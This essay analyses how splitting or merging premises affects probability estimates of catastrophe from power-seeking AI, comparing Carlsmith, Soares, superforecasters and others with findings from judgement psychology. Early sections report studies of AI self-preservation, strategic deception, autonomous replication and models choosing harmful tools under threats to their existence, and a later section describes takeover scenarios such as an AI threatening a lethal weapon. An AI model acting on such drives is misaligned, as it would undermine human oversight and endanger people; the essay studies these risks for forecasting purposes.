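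The common factor may also have little to do with planning towards goals. Petrova and Burden mention that developers might apply similar training to many behaviours at once, and the factor is correlated with general capability (0.72). Other work suggests that a single change in training can shift several kinds of misbehaviour together. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models to rate themselves on six dimensions of alignment. Ordinary models rated their own misalignment near zero, while a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on trivia rated itself the most misaligned of any model on every dimension. However, these are self-reports, and the dimensions are not a list of drives.

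Sehwag and colleagues varied the incentive. In their simulated tasks, a safe tool kept returning errors while a harmful one would have finished the job. They ran each of 979 scenarios under six kinds of pressure, including a shortage of resources, a threat to the model's continued existence and an offer of more power. Every kind made models more likely to choose the harmful tool, but model families differed in which affected them most. This fits the case for merging the drives into one premise quite well. Someone who doesn't know which model a company will deploy can't say which incentive will be most dangerous, but can still expect at least one to have some effect.

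On this evidence, a single credence for power-seeking is a rough but usable summary if any one drive is enough to cause harm. Models differ in a general tendency to misbehave, and the forecaster doesn't need to know which form the misbehavior will take. The summary is much worse if harm requires several properties in the same system, because the forecaster then needs to know whether a model that resists shutdown also gathers resources and hides what it is doing.

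Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) show in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* how uneven the evidence for such properties is. They graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 on eight properties, and judged how well each study measured what it set out to measure. They rated six properties, including self-preservation and strategic deception, "weakly plausible". The two studies of autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself without help, pointed in opposite directions. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities, so they can't be multiplied together.

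Uuk and colleagues did not model how the eight properties combine. They describe the properties as necessary for loss of control in one place and as contributing to it in another. If all eight are necessary, the conflicting evidence on replication and the evidence against situational awareness seriously weaken the case that models of that generation could escape control. If each only contributes, a system might be dangerous without replication or situational awareness. A single premise that "some AI systems will seek power" does not distinguish between these cases.

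## What judgement experiments show about splitting and merging

Psychologists have found that people who judge a chain of required events as a whole usually put its probability too high, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think that people who multiply many steps get answers that are too low. If the error psychologists found also happens with AI risk, merging required steps into one premise will raise the estimate, and the lower figure from separate steps may have been closer to the truth. If the drives are alternatives, merging them may instead lower the estimate, because people in experiments tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen.

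### When every part is required

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested both cases with bets in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the three kinds of event that participants could bet on:

- drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles are red (50%)
- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% are red, putting the marble back each time (48%)
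- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% are red (52%)

Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one in seven, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman think that people start from the chance of success on one draw, which is 90% for seven in a row and 10% for at least one in seven, and adjust it too little. They found something similar when they gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

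Tversky and Kahneman also cite a 1972 paper by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran for the finding that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions. The same three researchers studied chains of choices in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice* (1971).

The bets show only the direction of the error. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) measured its size. In the first experiment, 29 students watched 40 draws from each of five boxes of solid and striped marbles. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, or given kinds from two boxes at once. Their estimates were 3 percentage points too high on average for one box and 18 points too high for two. After another 40 draws from each box, the students ranked the two-box events better, but their estimates were still 17 points too high.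 About half the time, they rated a two-box event as more probable than one of its parts.

For most of the students who answered consistently, the best description was a weighted average:

estimate of P(A and B) = 0.8 × the lower probability + 0.2 × the higher one.

If the parts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, this rule gives 0.56, but the correct answer, found by multiplying, is 0.40. An average is never below its lowest part, however many parts there are. Nilsson and colleagues tested only pairs, but someone who averaged five independent drives at 60% each would estimate a 60% chance of all five occurring together, when the correct figure is about 8%.

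Nilsson and colleagues also describe an early study by Wyer that comes close to comparing a merged premise with a split one. Wyer asked people how likely someone was to have one attribute, to have another, and to have both. The participants' direct estimates for both were systematically higher than the product of their estimates for each attribute.

How often people make this error depends on the events they are judging. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, report that for some pairs of events, people rate both happening as more likely than one of them at least 80% of the time, while for other pairs they rarely do. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use several strategies. So a figure such as 18 points,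 which comes from experiments with marbles in boxes, shouldn't be applied to AI.

### Adding a motive

In some experiments, adding a requirement raised the estimate. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the best-known case, which used a description of a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. The great majority of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. When the description said only that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right.

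Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone. However, the invasion supplied a cause for the suspension that the forecasters might not have thought of.

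Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. Half of them read that he had killed an employee, and the other half read that he had killed an employee to prevent him from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing above drug addiction, compared with 50% in the second.

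A list of AI drives is a list of motives, so it may have the same effect. "An AI system disables its monitoring so that nobody can change its goals" may seem more likely than "an AI system disables its monitoring", although it describes fewer possible futures. If a reader judges several required steps together as one story, splitting could raise the estimate. It should lower the estimate only if the reader assigns a probability to each step and multiplies them.

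Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together, and that the higher conditional probability raises their estimate of the joint probability. Someone estimating the probability that AI systems seek power and humanity loses control may think mainly about whether the first would lead to the second. Asking for the conditional probability separately would prevent that confusion. But Tversky and Kahneman also cite their earlier finding that the strength of a causal link biases judgements of conditional probability. An easily imagined link could therefore make a conditional estimate too high, which would counteract the insufficient updating that Yudkowsky describes.

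### When any part is enough

The classic study of alternatives is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978; reprinted in a 2012 collection). It used a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". One group saw the whole tree and divided 100 imagined breakdowns among the branches. Another group saw a tree without three of the main branches, so breakdowns from those causes belonged under "all other problems".

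"Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation" (1978) tested how people divide breakdowns among the possible reasons a car won't start. When some branches were removed from the tree, both students and experienced mechanics moved too few of those breakdowns to "all other problems". People also assigned more breakdowns to a branch when it was split. However, adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects, which suggests that splitting matters mostly when it makes some causes more visible than others.

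Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing breakdowns: people can't think of the omitted causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. They found that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about the branches could add to it. This supports Dung's doubt that adding a fifth category for "everything else" would fix a list of survival stories.

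Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. If s(H) is the support someone can find for a hypothesis H, and s(A) the support for the alternative, then

judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

People usually think of more support for a hypothesis when it is unpacked, meaning that some of the possibilities it covers are named. For example, they judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more probable than death from "natural causes".

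If someone's support for "AI systems will seek power" is 3 and their support for its denial is 7, the judged probability is 3/10, or 30%. If naming self-protection, resource acquisition and other reasons for seeking power raises the support from 3 to 5, the judged probability rises to 5/12, or 42%. Listing reasons why AI systems might leave people in control has the opposite effect. If the list raises support for the denial from 7 to 12, the judged probability falls from 30% to 20%. Describing four ways for humanity to survive, as *AI Survival Stories* does, may therefore make catastrophe seem less likely even before the reader multiplies any probabilities.

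People might raise their estimate of a possibility simply because they take its mention as a hint that it matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit was plainly arbitrary, but the estimates for the different digits still totalled more than 100%. The effect was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies, so asking "in how many of 100 such futures?" might reduce it.

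Unpacking doesn't always raise the total. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which people estimated the probabilities of two possibilities, exactly one of which had to be true. The estimates sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less, whereas support theory predicts exactly 100%.

In other studies, people have rated a broad event as less likely than a narrower one that it includes. *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (1992) calls this error a disjunction fallacy. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found in two studies that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than A or than B. Participants weren't reading "or" as "one but not both". Their answers were consistent with averaging the two likelihoods. An average falls between the two, so it is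 too low for "A or B" and too high when both A and B are required.

### Which way would merging the drives move the estimate?

If the argument needs every drive, someone who switches from multiplying the drives' probabilities to judging a single premise will probably give a higher estimate, because direct judgements stay too close to the probability of one drive. If any one drive is enough, the switch will probably lower the estimate. For the five independent drives at 20% each, the total risk was 67%, but a person who averages would say 20%, and a person asked only about "power" may not think of all five.

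The early texts mostly treat one drive as enough, so on that reading, replacing their lists of drives with the word "power" should have lowered people's estimates. But the power premise can also merge Thorstad's three claims, all of which are needed for the premise to mean that AI systems will probably pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Judging those three claims together should raise the estimate. The experiments don't show which effect is larger.

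Support theory also fits the drives imperfectly. The causes of death in its examples are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should add up to the total. But an AI system could have all five drives at once, so adding up the separate risks would count some futures more than once. Part of the rise in estimated risk from naming the drives could come from this double counting, and part from remembering a danger that the word "power" had not brought to mind.

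### Does splitting make estimates more accurate?

In their second experiment, Nilsson and colleagues had 41 students estimate the chance for each box before judging pairs of boxes. The earlier estimates stayed on the screen for 20 students, while the other 21 had to remember them. The pair estimates were 8 percentage points too high when the numbers were visible and 20 points too high when they weren't. Both groups had estimated the parts, so the smaller error came from keeping the numbers in view.

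Even then, many students didn't multiply. In the last round, 8 of the 20 who could see their numbers rated a pair above one of its parts in less than 10% of trials, while another 6 did so in more than 90%. People may do better once someone explains the problem. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 students two arguments about which of two sequences of die rolls was more probable, 76% chose the valid argument.

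The same data also partly support Soares's worry about middling estimates. In the first experiment, the two boxes with 95% solid marbles received average estimates of 83% and 82%, while a box with 20% received 32%. The table shows what a typical student would get from these averages by multiplying, and by using the weighted average that most students seemed to use. Nilsson and colleagues did not report these combinations.

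| Share of solid marbles in the two boxes | Correct chance of two solid marbles | Multiplying the average estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 90% | 68% | 82% |
| 80% and 50% | 40% | 38% | 57% |
| 50% and 20% | 10% | 17% | 36% |

Multiplying does much better in the last two rows, but it does worse than averaging when both events are very likely. The underestimate also grows with the number of likely steps. Ten independent events at 95% have a 60% chance of all happening, but someone who estimates each at 83% and multiplies gets 16%. Whether splitting helps therefore depends partly on how probable the steps are, which Soares and Carlsmith disagree about.

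The pull towards the middle was weaker in the second experiment, where students saw at least 100 draws from each box. For a box with 85% coloured marbles, the average estimate was 83% among students who could see their numbers and 78% among those who couldn't. Nobody can observe 100 worlds with advanced AI, so the pull might well be stronger in estimates of AI risk.

The boxes also differ from AI risk because draws from separate boxes are independent, so the correct answer is the product of their probabilities and any higher estimate is a mistake. If AI drives share a source, someone who gives all of them together a higher probability than the product of their separate estimates may be overestimating a conjunction, or may have noticed that the drives are connected.

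### A ten-step forecast of transformative AI

Few people publish both a direct estimate for a question about AI and one made by multiplying probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) come close in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that by 2043 artificial general intelligence (AGI) will do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They forecast a technology rather than a catastrophe, but their argument has the same form as Carlsmith's.

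| Required step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Enough chips and electrical power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
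| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the result "a much lower number than we otherwise intuit", and the contest's judges had given estimates between about 10% and 45%. The work on conjunctions suggests that these direct impressions were too high, since the outcome needs many things to go right. Yudkowsky would explain the gap by saying that the product is too low. Ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 58% to give the same result, which is the sort of middling figure he warns about.

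"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" admits that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". It responds that its steps are too general to leave out alternative routes, and that its estimates are adjusted for a world on its way to AGI. In that world, it expects chip factories and power plants to be built much faster than today, which raises one estimate, and it expects more regulation and a greater danger of war, which lowers two others. It also uses the same framework to argue that transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100, so the format doesn't force a low answer.

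The step on chips is one place to check their updating. The 16% for running costs combines a range of guesses about how much computation AGI will need with another about how much hardware will improve. About 10 of those 16 percentage points come from futures in which AGI needs no more than a hundred-thousandth of the computation they attribute to a human brain. Making enough chips should be much easier in those futures. Yet they give the chip step only 46%, even though they name computing and power needs as its greatest uncertainty. That figure could still be right, because replacing hundreds of millions of workers would take a lot of hardware anyway, but a reader who thinks the two steps should be more closely linked would raise it.

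Nobody can score the forecast before 2043. Progress since June 2023 bears mainly on the first three steps, and less on robots, wars or pandemics. AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which counts in favour of the algorithms step. The learning step was given only 40% because people need 20 to 30 years of practice, one attempt after another, to master complex jobs, and the models' progress weakens that reason. On costs, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a system doing as much computation as a brain would cost at least $250,000 an hour on 2023 hardware. Current models do skilled work for far less, so AGI may need much less computation than a brain.

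If the first two steps were certain and the other figures stayed the same, the total would rise from 0.4% to 1.7%. If the cost step were certain too, the total would be about 10%. But the other seven figures shouldn't all stay the same, because cheap AGI would also make the chip step easier.

### Which failures people remember

Famous failures are weak evidence of how often multiplying probabilities goes wrong. Silver's six-stage forecast became an example because Trump won the nomination. A forecaster who used the same method to give 2% to a candidate who then lost would have attracted no attention, however poor the reasoning.

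One could make an equally selective case against judging outcomes as a whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They grade 27 as overoptimistic and the other four as not yet decided, though they allow that pilot taxi services might make some of the 27 correct. A working self-driving car needs many things to go right, so the list fits Tversky and Kahneman's claim that people are too optimistic about plans because they overestimate the probability of conjunctions. But many of the predictions came from the heads of companies developing or selling the technology, who had other reasons to sound confident. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also collected the predictions to argue that progress takes longer than people expect.

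A fair comparison would need a large set of questions chosen before anyone knew the answers. Some forecasters would estimate the probability of each outcome directly, and others would multiply the probabilities of its steps. The set would have to include many events that are in fact very likely, because the marble estimates suggest that multiplying does worst on those.

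## One AI risk argument estimated in three, five and six steps

Nobody has run that comparison for AI catastrophe, but Carlsmith gave credences for six-premise and three-premise versions of his argument, and Soares then gave his own for both. Each could see both versions, so this wasn't an experiment. Their figures still show roughly how much of their disagreement could come from the number of steps.

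### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises are about highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power over people would bring them. The table gives Carlsmith's 2021 credences for the period up to 2070, each conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Credence | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
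| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work without planning |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and tests may reveal many problems |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may come first and prompt a response |
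| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had thought about this premise very little |

An existential catastrophe here means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The six credences multiply to 5.1%.

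Carlsmith didn't think the total was stable. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high figures for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but he gave no new credences for the premises. Raising each of the first five by only 15% of its value (for example, from 65% to 75% or from 40% to 46%) would double the total, as would raising the fifth alone from 40% to 80%. The later figure therefore reflects a change of mind about AI and is not evidence about the effect of splitting the argument.

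### The same argument in three premises

In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument in three premises. He kept the first at 65%. He assigned 35% to the second, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and 20% to the third, that deployed misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%.

The third premise combines the last three premises of the long version, so the power premise no longer appears as a separate claim. His estimates for those three multiply to 24.7%, but he put the merged premise at 20%. A habit of giving middling answers would have made the merged figure higher.

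The two figures have slightly different conditions, because the short version drops the premise about incentives. Its later premises also cover futures in which nobody has a strong reason to build these systems. Carlsmith gives this as his reason for lowering 40% to 35%. His figures imply a credence for the second premise in those extra futures, which we can call *x*:

0.35 = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × *x*, so *x* = 0.15.

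Futures with strong incentives then make up 0.32/0.35, or 91%, of the futures in which the second premise is true. If the last three steps have a 24.7% chance when incentives are strong, the merged premise should get at least 24.7% × 0.32/0.35, or 22.6%, even if disempowerment never happens without strong incentives. So the difference in conditions can explain nearly half of the fall from 24.7% to 20%.

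The totals are also slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six premises of the long version are true, the three premises of the short version are true as well, so the short version must be at least as probable. Its total is instead about half a percentage point lower, a gap that rounding could easily produce. With 25% instead of 20% for the merged premise, the short version's total would have been 5.7%.

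The close match between 5.1% and 4.6% is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because Carlsmith had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, since by then he was used to thinking with the six premises.

### Soares at both lengths

*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives Soares's credences for the three-premise version as 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares suspected that using six premises would give him a lower probability. To check, he assigned credences to the six premises off the cuff, to the nearest five percentage points: 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. These multiply to 69%.

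| | Three premises | Six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Soares | 77% | 69% |

Soares's total fell, as he expected, but about half of the fall came from his lower estimate for a premise that wasn't split. He is certain about the incentives, so adding that premise doesn't change the total. The premise about the difficulty of alignment has the same meaning and conditions in both versions, but he gave it 95% the first time and 90% the second. That change alone lowers the total from 77% to 73%.

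The other half comes from splitting the last claim into three parts. He had given the whole claim 95%, but he gave the parts 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 90%. He could have kept the original 95% by raising the two lower figures to about 97.5%, but someone who rounds to the nearest five points has to choose between 95% and 100%. Some of the reluctance to give extreme probabilities may therefore just be a preference for round numbers.

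Carlsmith's and Soares's totals differ from each other far more than either changes between the two versions. Going from three premises to six multiplied Carlsmith's total by 1.13 and Soares's by 0.90. Soares's total is 17 times Carlsmith's with three premises and 13 times with six. Both totals might still be lower than one-step estimates would be, but a bias that affected both men equally wouldn't explain why they disagree.

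In the three-premise version, Soares's credence is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the arrival of the technology, 2.7 times for the difficulty of alignment, and almost five times for disempowerment. On disempowerment, they disagree about how people would respond to an early disaster. Soares calls the coronavirus pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risk, and he expects that governments still won't ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. He sees no reason they would do better with AI, which has large benefits and powerful companies behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but answered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that he thinks are instructive about how societies react. He writes in his report that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States.

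In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith explains the gap by saying that he gives more weight to hopeful possibilities on many separate questions, including how hard alignment is, how fast AI improves and how competently people respond. He therefore has substantial doubt about several premises where Soares is above 90%, and he says "this adds up". Someone who suspects the multiple-stage fallacy could accept this description and still object that the doubts are less separate than they look.

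Carlsmith also suggested an argument with only two steps. The first is that AGI arrives by 2070. The second is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who think catastrophe very probable in that case, are right. Suppose you give the first step a 65% chance and the second 25%, and you think that if AGI arrives by then, the risk is 90% if they are right and 3% if they are wrong. Your total is 0.65 × (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.03), or about 16%. These aren't Carlsmith's numbers, but they show how someone who is fairly sceptical at every step might reach a much higher figure by considering whose general outlook to trust.

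### Did the reviewers' totals differ from their products?

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked outside readers to review his report and give their own probability estimates. The overall estimates in the twelve public reviews range from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's 77% or more.

Nine reviewers gave a figure for each of the six premises as well as an overall probability, which didn't have to be the product of the six. For eight of them, the overall probability matches the product apart from rounding. Tarsney's credences, for instance, multiply to 3.5%, which is also his overall figure. These reviewers probably multiplied, or adjusted their credences until the total looked right, so their answers can't show what they would have said if asked only for the total.

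The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher with much shorter timelines than Carlsmith. His six credences multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern and argued for giving some weight to pessimists' views. Part of the 21-point difference could come from routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out, but those routes would have to be very dangerous to explain all of it. He gave a 23% chance that the technology wouldn't arrive by 2070 and a 33% chance that it would arrive but some later premise would be false. If all the extra risk lies in futures where the technology arrives but a later premise is false, the chance of catastrophe in those futures is 64%. It seems more likely that he also thought his product was too low for the futures it did cover.

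Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to assign credences to the same premises. The table shows their median credences from May 2023 alongside the other two sets.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology arrives | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
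| Alignment is harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Damaging power-seeking | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

All three columns have six steps, so the differences between them must come from beliefs about AI or from how people answer such questions. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did (42% against 21%), but gave the last three a far lower one (0.5% against 25%). Most of the gap on the last three comes from disempowerment, where their median was an eighth of his, and only a small part comes from their 25% for the power premise.

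The superforecasters' median for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Such a gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent, so it doesn't show that multiplying lowers an estimate. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. One gives 20% and 90%, another gives 90% and 20%, and the third gives 20% to both. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. Multiplying each forecaster's own two figures gives 18%, 18% and 4%, and the median of those is 18%.

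Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether the product of their premise estimates differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. This was the right question to ask, but they got it only after working through all the premises. The medians don't show how they answered.

The superforecasters also answered a separate pair of questions that comes closer to a short version of the argument. Their median estimates were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than double the 1% for the six premises, but the longer period could account for the whole difference. The two surveys also defined the technology differently, which may be why the estimate for the first step was 80% in one and 40% in the other.

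### When the credences are themselves uncertain

The estimates so far give each step a single probability, but you may not know whose number to trust. Suppose an argument has two steps, and you think the right probability for each is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, independently of the other. The four equally likely totals are then 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, with a mean of 25% and a median of 9%. A high probability for one step can't make up for a low one for the other, because multiplying by even 100% doesn't raise the total.

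The gap widens with more steps. With six such steps, the mean is 1.6%, while the geometric mean (the 64th root of the product of all 64 possible totals) is 0.07%. So when a long argument has very uncertain steps, the typical total can be tiny even if the mean isn't.

In 2022, a health economist used this effect to argue that the risk from AI is probably lower than most people who study it believe. He surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument, assuming that somebody builds advanced AI. Their answers gave a risk of 18.7% before he allowed for uncertainty. He then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by drawing a random person's answer for every step. About half of these forecasts put the risk below 3%, while about 5% put it at 50% or more. He summarised them with the geometric mean of their odds (the chance that something happens divided by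 the chance that it doesn't), which gave a risk of 1.6%.

But someone who asks how probable catastrophe is needs the mean. In the two-step example, you think the risk has a one in four chance of being 81%, a one in two chance of being 9%, and a one in four chance of being 1%. By the rule for total probability, your credence in catastrophe is 25%. If a ticket paid $100 if catastrophe happened, its fair price to you would be $25, and you would lose money on average by selling it for $9. The median is useful for judging whether the risk is more likely to be above or below a certain level. That can help in deciding what to study next, because finding out whether we are in one of the low-risk worlds or one of the few very dangerous ones may be very valuable.

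The random draws also break up any connection between one person's answers. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment is often pessimistic about disempowerment too, but an artificial forecast takes the two answers from different people. The economist acknowledged that his method breaks down when the steps are correlated. The nine reviewers who gave all six credences show how much this can matter:

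| Way of combining the nine reviewers' credences | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each reviewer's credences, then take the mean | 11.2% |
| Take the mean for each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's credences, then take the median | 3.5% |
| Multiply each reviewer's credences, then take the geometric mean | 1.2% |

If you think each of the nine people is equally likely to be right, your estimate should be their ordinary mean, 11.2%. Combining different people's answers to different premises halves that figure. The geometric mean is lower still, mostly because of Thorstad's estimate. Excluding it would raise the geometric mean to 4.7% and the ordinary mean only to 12.6%.

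Two other results from the survey bear more directly on the number of steps. Respondents also estimated the overall risk, and as a group their estimate was roughly the same as the product of their estimates for the separate steps. This is some evidence against a large bias from multiplying, though the same people answered both kinds of question in one sitting and may have made their answers agree. The economist also merged the six steps into four by multiplying some of each respondent's answers together before drawing at random. Very low totals became less common, while the geometric mean of the odds hardly changed. Nobody estimated the merged steps afresh, so this isolates the effect of uncertain inputs from the effect of asking people broader questions.

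### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

The more recent dispute concerns Bentham's Bulldog's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His argument has five stages, which he originally stated as ways catastrophe might not happen. Harms checked the meaning of each with him in conversation. The table's last column gives the risk that remains if the way in that row and all the earlier ones fail.

| Way to avoid catastrophe | Chance it works | Remaining risk |
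|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes such AI safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch dangerous AI, shut it down and ban it | 60% | 3.2% |
| Even advanced AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog defends these figures by saying they are conditional, and adds that people can also make the opposite error of not multiplying when an argument needs many things to be true. He thinks Silver's forecast was different because a candidate who had survived three stages was very likely to survive the rest. But he says that even if AI systems are misaligned and no early disaster has prompted a ban, it is far from guaranteed that everyone dies.

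Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but thinks this case has all three of the faults Yudkowsky described. He objects most to the phrase "the outside view on each step", which Bentham's Bulldog used to explain why he hadn't moved closer to the much higher estimates of several people he respects.

The objection is especially strong when the outside view comes from other people's estimates. If you average their answers to each step separately, you lose the connections between each person's answers, as happened with the nine reviewers. A respected colleague's overall figure of 20% or 30% contains information about those connections.

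Even so, the last column of the table shows that insufficient updating can explain only part of the disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares. If better methods were certain to fail once ordinary training had failed, the total would rise from 2.6% to 8.6%. If every later safeguard were certain to fail too, it would be 27%. Correcting the last three figures can't raise it further, because Bentham's Bulldog estimates only a 27% chance that somebody builds dangerous AI and ordinary training doesn't make it safe. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty must therefore depend partly on a different view of ordinary training.

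Bentham's Bulldog's stages also contain smaller steps. In Harms's paraphrase, the fourth way to survive works only if people catch the AI systems behaving dangerously, shut them down, ban them worldwide and use the delay to solve alignment. If each of those four steps had an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the fourth way would have a 41% chance of working instead of 60%, and the estimated risk of catastrophe would be 3.8%. Splitting this stage raises the estimated risk because the stage is a route to survival.

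The five stages also neglect routes to catastrophe other than misuse. Harms adds that one power-seeking system might take control even if the great majority were aligned, for instance by threatening to release a weapon that would kill all organic life. AI systems might also gradually displace people by outcompeting them or pressuring them to give up what makes them human in order to keep up. The second stage covers the single-system case badly because it counts as success if the large majority of systems are aligned.

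Leaving out the first stage only raises the total from 2.6% to 2.9%, but including it makes the review harder to compare with the book. Bentham's Bulldog counts a global ban among the reasons why nobody might build such AI, whereas the book's title is about what happens if somebody does. Harms complains that combining whether anyone will build it with what happens if they do lets a forecaster treat the possibility of stopping as a reason not to worry, when he and his colleagues are asking for a ban.

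Most of the remaining disagreement is about training. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Bentham's Bulldog thinks enough of this will probably produce AI that behaves well, because it already seems to have done so. Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned and current models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He thinks this training teaches a system to please its raters, so a model trained by slaveholders would learn to argue for slavery. A reader of Harms's reply suggested that Bentham's Bulldog had meant current alignment methods in general, and Harms conceded that much of this criticism might then not apply.

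If Harms is right that neither ordinary training nor better methods will work, and Bentham's Bulldog is right about everything else, the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 29%. That is about 11 times what Bentham's Bulldog originally estimated. The remaining gap between 29% and near-certainty depends on whether people would shut down dangerous systems after a near-disaster, which was also a large part of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares.

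## How finely to split an argument before assigning probabilities

Carlsmith and Soares both accept that some claims should be split into steps and others shouldn't. Carlsmith thinks an argument has a "true conjunctiveness", roughly the number of separate things that have to happen, and that a good formulation captures all of it and no more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says this takes "discriminating taste", and that neither a ban on long lists nor a general preference for alternative routes will achieve it.

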